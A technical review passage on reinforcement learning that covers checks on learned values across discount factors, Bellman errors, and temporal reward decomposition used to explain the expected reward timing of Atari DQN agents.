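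Some errors can be detected without knowing the true values. If no reward is negative, V must rise with γ, or stay level if all the reward is immediate, because every weight γ^t grows or stays the same. If the network's estimate falls as γ rises, at least one of the two estimates is wrong. This check doesn't apply when rewards can be negative. In the second of Samiei and colleagues' forks, where a loss follows an equal gain, the correct value of the right branch falls from 12.5 at γ = 0.5 to 4.5 at γ = 0.9.

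Under the same condition, ln V must be convex in ln γ, because its slope is the mean reward time, which never falls as γ rises. So the delay decoded from a pair of higher discount factors can't be shorter than the delay decoded from a lower pair. The table applies this test to a reward of 1 after 5 steps, with one value wrong by 10%.

| Error | Delay from 0.9 and 0.95 | Delay from 0.95 and 0.99 | Test |
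|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 | passes |
| Value at 0.99 too high | 5.0 | 7.3 | passes |
| Value at 0.99 too low | 5.0 | 2.4 | fails |
| Value at 0.95 too high | 6.8 | 2.7 | fails |
| Value at 0.95 too low | 3.1 | 7.6 | passes |

The test misses the 10% overestimate at γ = 0.99 because a second, more distant reward would have a similar effect on the values. It also can't detect a mixture of policies, because the optimal value at each γ is the largest of all the policies' values, and the maximum of convex functions is convex.

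Another check works with rewards of any sign. According to *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026), if the value function is zero in every state at one discount factor, it is zero at all of them. Likewise, a value function that is constant across states at one discount factor is constant across states at every other, though the constant may differ. If V equals c everywhere, the expected immediate reward in every state must be c(1 − γ), and a reward that is the same everywhere gives a constant value at any discount factor. So if a network's values vary between states at a horizon of 10 steps but not at 100, at least one of the two sets is wrong. This check would catch some of the networks that Sherstan and colleagues found giving nearly the same value for every position.

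The most useful check is the Bellman error, which is the average of r + γV(s′, γ) − V(s, γ) over the transitions that follow a state. It should be zero at every discount factor. Recorded transitions don't depend on γ, so they can also test discount factors left out of training. Any squaring has to come after averaging, because chance makes individual errors nonzero even when the values are correct. If a final reward is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the correct value is 1 and each error is 1 or −1. The transitions must come from the policy whose values the network estimates.

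A small Bellman error is weaker evidence of accurate values at long horizons, where small errors add up over more steps. The error can also be zero in most states even when the values are wrong. If the value at γ = 0.99 is 10% too high in every state, V(s) and γV(s′) are too high by the same amount on any step without reward, so the error is nonzero only on steps with reward, where it is −0.1 for a reward of 1. The test therefore has to include transitions with rewards, which may be rare.

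### Checks against observed returns

The remaining check is to let the agent act from a given state, record the rewards, and compare their discounted sum with the network's value. The same recording works for every discount factor, because γ only changes the weights on the rewards. Modayil and colleagues checked their robot's predictions against later sensor readings in this way.

The two tests are closely related because adding up the Bellman errors along a complete episode, each multiplied by γ^t, gives the observed return minus the value at the start. For the reward of 1 after 5 steps, the return at γ = 0.99 is 0.951, and a value that is 10% too high is 1.046. The difference of −0.095 is the single error of −0.1, discounted over 5 steps. Comparing returns thus reveals small errors that might look harmless individually but add up over many steps.

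Estimating values by averaging recorded returns takes more data at longer horizons. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, cutting a recording off after 1,000 steps changes the return by at most about 0.004 at γ = 0.99, but by up to 368 at γ = 0.999. Returns also vary more between episodes at long horizons, so an accurate average requires more episodes.

Recorded rewards can also test the decoder, since averaging them at each future step gives the reward schedule it should have produced. With enough recordings from a state, decoding is unnecessary there. The recordings are most useful for measuring the error in the decoded times at a sample of states, some close to reward and some far from it. That error is the best available guide to the error at other states where nobody can replay the future, provided the agent still follows the same policy there.

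## Temporal reward decomposition in Atari agents

Towers and colleagues avoid inversion by training a network to output the reward schedule directly. For each action, the network outputs the expected reward at each of the next N steps and a single total for all later rewards. They call this temporal reward decomposition (TRD).

### A vector in place of a value

In the paper's example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. At γ = 0.95, going up has a value of 3.26 and going down 3.52. These values are close, even though one route gives a single large reward and the other gives four small ones. With N = 4, the network's outputs show this difference.

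| Action | Now | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps or later | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Each entry includes its discount, so dividing the entry for step i by γ^i gives the expected reward at that step. The entries add up to the ordinary Q-value because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The agent takes the action whose entries have the largest sum.

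The network learns each entry by temporal differences. After the agent takes an action, receives a reward r and reaches a new state, the network computes the vector for the best action there. The target for the first entry is r. The target for each later entry except the last is γ times the entry one place earlier in the new state's vector, since a reward three steps from the new state is four steps from the old one. The last entry's target is γ times the sum of the new vector's last two entries.

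On the drone's upward route, the vector one step before the chest is (0, 3.80, 0, 0, 0), and a step earlier it is (0, 0, 3.61, 0, 0). With each earlier step, the reward moves one entry to the right and shrinks by 5%. Once it reaches the last entry, it stays there and keeps shrinking. If the drone starts two steps further back, the last entry is 2.94, which could equally mean a chest worth 3.61 four steps away. So beyond N steps, a reward's size again can't be distinguished from its delay.

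Towers and colleagues first tried a simpler loss that compared only the sum of the entries with the usual Q-learning target. The entries didn't converge to the expected rewards, which is unsurprising because any five numbers that add up to 3.26 fit that target perfectly. If all five outputs start at zero and can change independently, each receives the same correction, and they all end at 0.65. The separate targets work because they specify the step at which each reward arrived, which the sum discards.

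Predicting far ahead takes many outputs, so Towers and colleagues also let each entry cover a group of w steps. Predicting thirty rewards takes 30 entries at w = 1 but only six at w = 5. With N = 2 and w = 2, the vector for going down is (0.95, 1.76, 0.81). Grouping hides where in a group a reward falls, but the entry still gives the reward's size fairly well, because at w = 5 and γ = 0.99 a reward at the end of a group counts only 4% less than one at the start.

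### Fixed-horizon values

The same information is available from values that simply stop counting after h steps. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, learn one such value for every horizon from 1 to H. The target for horizon h is

r + γV^(h−1)(s′)

where V^(h−1) is the value for the next shorter horizon (the h − 1 is a label, not a power) and V^0 is always zero. Subtracting the value for four steps from the value for five leaves the discounted expected reward at the fifth step. In TRD's terms, V^h is the sum of the first h entries. Sutton described the procedure in 1988 but didn't test it, because its cost grows in proportion to H. De Asis and colleagues point out that a computer can make the H updates in parallel. A learner that sums n rewards at a time also needs only H/n values. For H = 100, this cuts the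 work per step from 100 operations to 19 at n = 10, but the reward times are then known only to within ten steps, as with grouping in TRD.

The target for a fixed-horizon value never includes that value, which makes learning more stable. De Asis and colleagues tested this on a seven-state problem known to make ordinary TD learning diverge, and the 100-step value converged consistently over 1,000 runs. For a fixed policy, the first N entries in TRD have the same advantage, but the last entry does not because its target includes itself.

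They also found a way to learn a hyperbolic value without learning a set of exponentially discounted ones. The target for horizon h weights the reward by 1/(1 + k(H − h)) and leaves the next value undiscounted. This works because the horizon label gives the number of steps elapsed, H − h, which an ordinary value function doesn't track.

When the agent learns to act, the fixed-horizon version can mix values from different policies, because De Asis and colleagues let each horizon choose its own best action. In the first of Samiei and colleagues' forks, left gives 10 at once and right gives 200 after four steps. Without discounting, the best value is 10 for horizons up to four steps and 200 for five. Subtracting each horizon's value from the next gives a reward of 10 now and 190 after four steps, which neither branch offers. In De Asis and colleagues' random grid worlds, most disagreements between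 horizons about the best action occurred at the short ones. TRD avoids this problem by choosing one next action based on the sum of all its entries and using that action to update every entry, so they all describe the same policy.

### Retraining Atari agents

Towers and colleagues started from published Atari agents that use DQN, a neural network that learns Q-values from stored experience. They used each agent as a teacher for a new network with TRD outputs. This student trained on a million steps of the teacher's stored experience and then on four million steps of its own play. Besides the TRD loss, it had a second loss that penalised it for choosing different actions from the teacher.

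Towers and colleagues tried different values of N and w on three games, with three training runs for each setting. The students approached their teachers' scores at every setting, and larger N did no visible harm, which surprised the researchers. Towers and colleagues then used N = 40 for their explanations, but the scores they report are from agents with N = 25 and one random seed.

| Game | Teacher | Student (N = 25) |
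|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms Pacman | 2,433 | 2,756 |

The students scored 3%, 9% and 13% higher. One seed is too few to show that TRD improves play, but the result suggests that the extra outputs don't harm it. Training ran about 10% slower, at 248 steps per second instead of 274. Part of the slowdown comes from running the teacher alongside the student, which is no longer needed once retraining ends.

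### Forecasts, attention and alternative actions

In one Space Invaders position, the expected rewards of the student with N = 40 peak every eight or nine steps. The first two peaks are sharp, at 6 and 15 steps, but the third is spread over steps 23 and 24 and the fourth over steps 30 to 40. In a Breakout position, the peaks are about 15 steps apart. In Ms Pacman, they come every three steps and stay sharp until about step 25. Towers and colleagues say they don't know whether more training would sharpen the later peaks or whether randomness in the games prevents it.

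Towers and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a chosen output, to single entries of the vector. In one Breakout position, the expected reward one step ahead depended mostly on the ball, while the expected reward 40 steps ahead depended more on the bricks. This makes sense because the remaining bricks determine what the agent can still hit. But in a position near the end of a game, the ball mattered more for the distant reward, and they can't explain why. An ordinary Q-value gives only one map for all future rewards, so it wouldn't show either pattern.

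The third kind of explanation is the difference between two actions' vectors. In the submarine game Seaquest, the difference between firing and doing nothing has one spike up and one spike down, after which the two forecasts are the same. If the agent doesn't fire now, it will probably fire a moment later and collect the same reward slightly late. In River Raid, moving left instead of right raises an expected reward from 0.2 to 0.8. Only the first action differs in these comparisons, and the agent is assumed to play as usual afterwards.

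Towers and colleagues interpret the height of a peak as the agent's confidence that it will get the reward. The height gives a probability only if the reward is either zero or one fixed amount. DQN agents clip every reward to between −1 and 1, so in these games an expected reward of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a reward of 1. Without clipping, a one-in-eight chance of the drone's treasure of 4 would give an expected reward of 0.5, the same as an even chance of a coin. Clipping removes this ambiguity, but it also makes aliens worth different numbers of points all count as 1. Grouping time steps brings back a similar problem, because an entry of 1 for five steps could mean one certain reward or two rewards that each have an even chance.

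Even where the probability is well defined, it describes the game and the policy, so a tall peak is not evidence that the network's estimate is reliable. A network that has rarely seen a position can output 0.9 and be badly wrong.

### Forecasts nobody scored

Towers and colleagues check the forecasts against what they know about the games. An agent in Space Invaders can shoot only periodically, so periodic rewards are plausible. This supports the spacing of the peaks but not their position, because someone who knows the rules still can't tell whether the next reward is six steps away or four.

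Their numerical checks compare game scores and measure the squared difference between the student's summed Q-values and the teacher's, which became small at all settings, especially with w = 1. A network could pass both checks while putting the right total at the wrong steps. De Asis and colleagues went a little further by comparing a frozen agent's values with the returns that followed in one randomly chosen episode. The agent had learned to land a spacecraft at H = 64. Its values matched the returns fairly well, while an ordinary DQN's were too high, but this comparison also tested only sums.

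Scoring the forecasts would take little extra work. One could let the student play, store its 40 predictions at every step, and compare them with the next 40 rewards. When it predicts 0.8 for six steps ahead, a reward should arrive six steps later about 80% of the time. Towers and colleagues published the weights of their trained networks, so others can run this test.

Ruggeri and colleagues use fixed-horizon TD learning to predict the outcomes of an existing policy at each future step. They checked these predictions in Taxi, a small grid game, against exact answers from dynamic programming. The games in which temporal reward decomposition (TRD) is most useful are too large to solve exactly, so predictions there can only be compared with recorded play.

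### Whose expectations a retrained network shows

The student's forecasts come from a network created after the teacher learned to play. This matters a good deal to someone trying to understand the teacher, but little if the student replaces the teacher, because the student's forecasts add up to the Q-values used to choose its actions.

Similar Q-values don't imply similar expected futures, because different futures can have the same total reward. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, give a proof using a small branching maze. Both first moves lead to a reward of 2 if the agent then plays well, so both have a value of 2, and the value of the starting state can't show which route the agent will take. They conclude that no method can in general recover an agent's expected future from its Q-values after training, so the information has to be collected while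 the agent learns.

The second loss in the retraining helps because it pushes the student towards the teacher's choices. If the two play identically, an accurate student correctly forecasts the rewards the teacher will get, but that is still different from what the teacher learned to expect. Yau and colleagues show this with a blackjack agent trained on a small, fixed set of stored games. The agent stops taking cards too early because its training made it overestimate its chance of going bust. Simulating the game forward shows what would really happen if it took a card, which hides the reason for its caution. A student that gets four million steps of fresh play could hide the teacher's mistake in the same way, by correcting it in its own forecasts.

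The proposed remedy is essentially to learn a successor representation alongside the Q-values, using the same updates. If both start at zero, the discounted visits multiplied by the rewards equal the Q-values throughout training, even when the Q-values are wrong. With only one discount factor, the table of visits doesn't show when the agent expects reward. The proof also fails for deep networks, because they start from random weights.

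The same argument works for TRD. The targets for the entries add up to r plus γ times the next state's total, which is the ordinary Q-learning target. If the values are stored in a table that starts at zero and the step size is the same throughout, the entries therefore add up to the Q-value after every update. An agent trained with TRD from its first step would have a schedule that belongs to its own values, so the doubt about ownership comes from the retraining rather than the vector.

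Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, is wary of extracting information from a trained network because it is hard to confirm that the result is faithful to the original model, so he changes the network's outputs instead. If someone else has already trained the agent, retraining it this way means having to confirm that the new agent is a faithful copy of the original.

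Even the student doesn't use the timing separately when it chooses an action. Moving 0.5 from the entry for step 6 to the entry for step 15 changes the forecast but not the sum, so the action stays the same.

### TRD or a bank of values

An agent with four actions needs 164 outputs for TRD with N = 40, and 40 for a bank of ten discount factors. Both add little computation because most of the network is shared. They differ more in how they lose information. A bank covers all delays, but noise in its values blurs distant rewards during the inversion. TRD needs no inversion and keeps neighbouring steps separate up to N, but gives only a total for later rewards.

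The rewards that the forecast combines into a single total can make up most of an agent's Q-value. If an agent with γ = 0.99 receives steady rewards, 67% of its Q-value comes from beyond step 40, where the detailed part of the forecast ends. The detailed part would have to cover about 300 steps to bring that share below 5%. With w = 8, each of the 40 entries covers 8 steps, so together they would cover 320.

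TRD's errors accumulate because each entry learns from the one before it at the next state. An error of 0.01 in the same direction at every stage adds up to about 0.33 by the fortieth entry. Distant entries are therefore less reliable than near ones, but the effect is far milder than when an unconstrained inversion magnifies the errors in noisy values.

Converting a TRD vector into values at other discount factors is also easy, at least for short horizons. One removes the discount from each entry, applies a new one and adds up the results. At γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 beyond step 40 could change the value by no more than 0.15. A network that takes γ as an input can also give values at different discount factors, but it does not show the separate rewards. In both cases, the values are still for the policy that the agent learned.

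### Explaining an agent without retraining it

Neither approach can read reward times from an ordinary agent that has only one value per action. Ruggeri and colleagues leave the agent unchanged and train a separate predictor for its policy, which covers other events as well as rewards. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that explains agents through a language model, doesn't train a predictor. It runs a simulator forward from the current state and action to get the most probable trajectory, and reads the rewards from that. This requires a simulator, which may not exist for a real task. A single trajectory also leaves out alternatives, so a reward with a 40% chance of arriving at step 5 might not appear, whereas TRD would show 0.4.

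Both methods predict what will actually happen under the policy, so when the agent's values are wrong, as with the cautious blackjack player, they don't show the mistaken expectation behind its action.

Explanations of this kind are still uncommon. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 31 works that explain an action by its expected outcome, fewer than for any other way of explaining actions. Ten of them focus on rewards, often splitting the total by source. For the drone, that would separate coins from treasure but not show when either arrives, and Towers and colleagues suggest splitting rewards by both source and time.

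Towers's thesis also tests whether people can use such explanations. A language model turned the forecasts into plain sentences, and 100 participants tried to identify the goal of an unknown Ms Pacman agent from several kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Towers reports that his temporal explanations were significantly more effective than the two baselines, but those explanations also include videos of similar past decisions, so the result can't be attributed to TRD alone. The task also measures whether participants can identify the agent's goal, which they could do from a forecast whose reward times are off by several steps.
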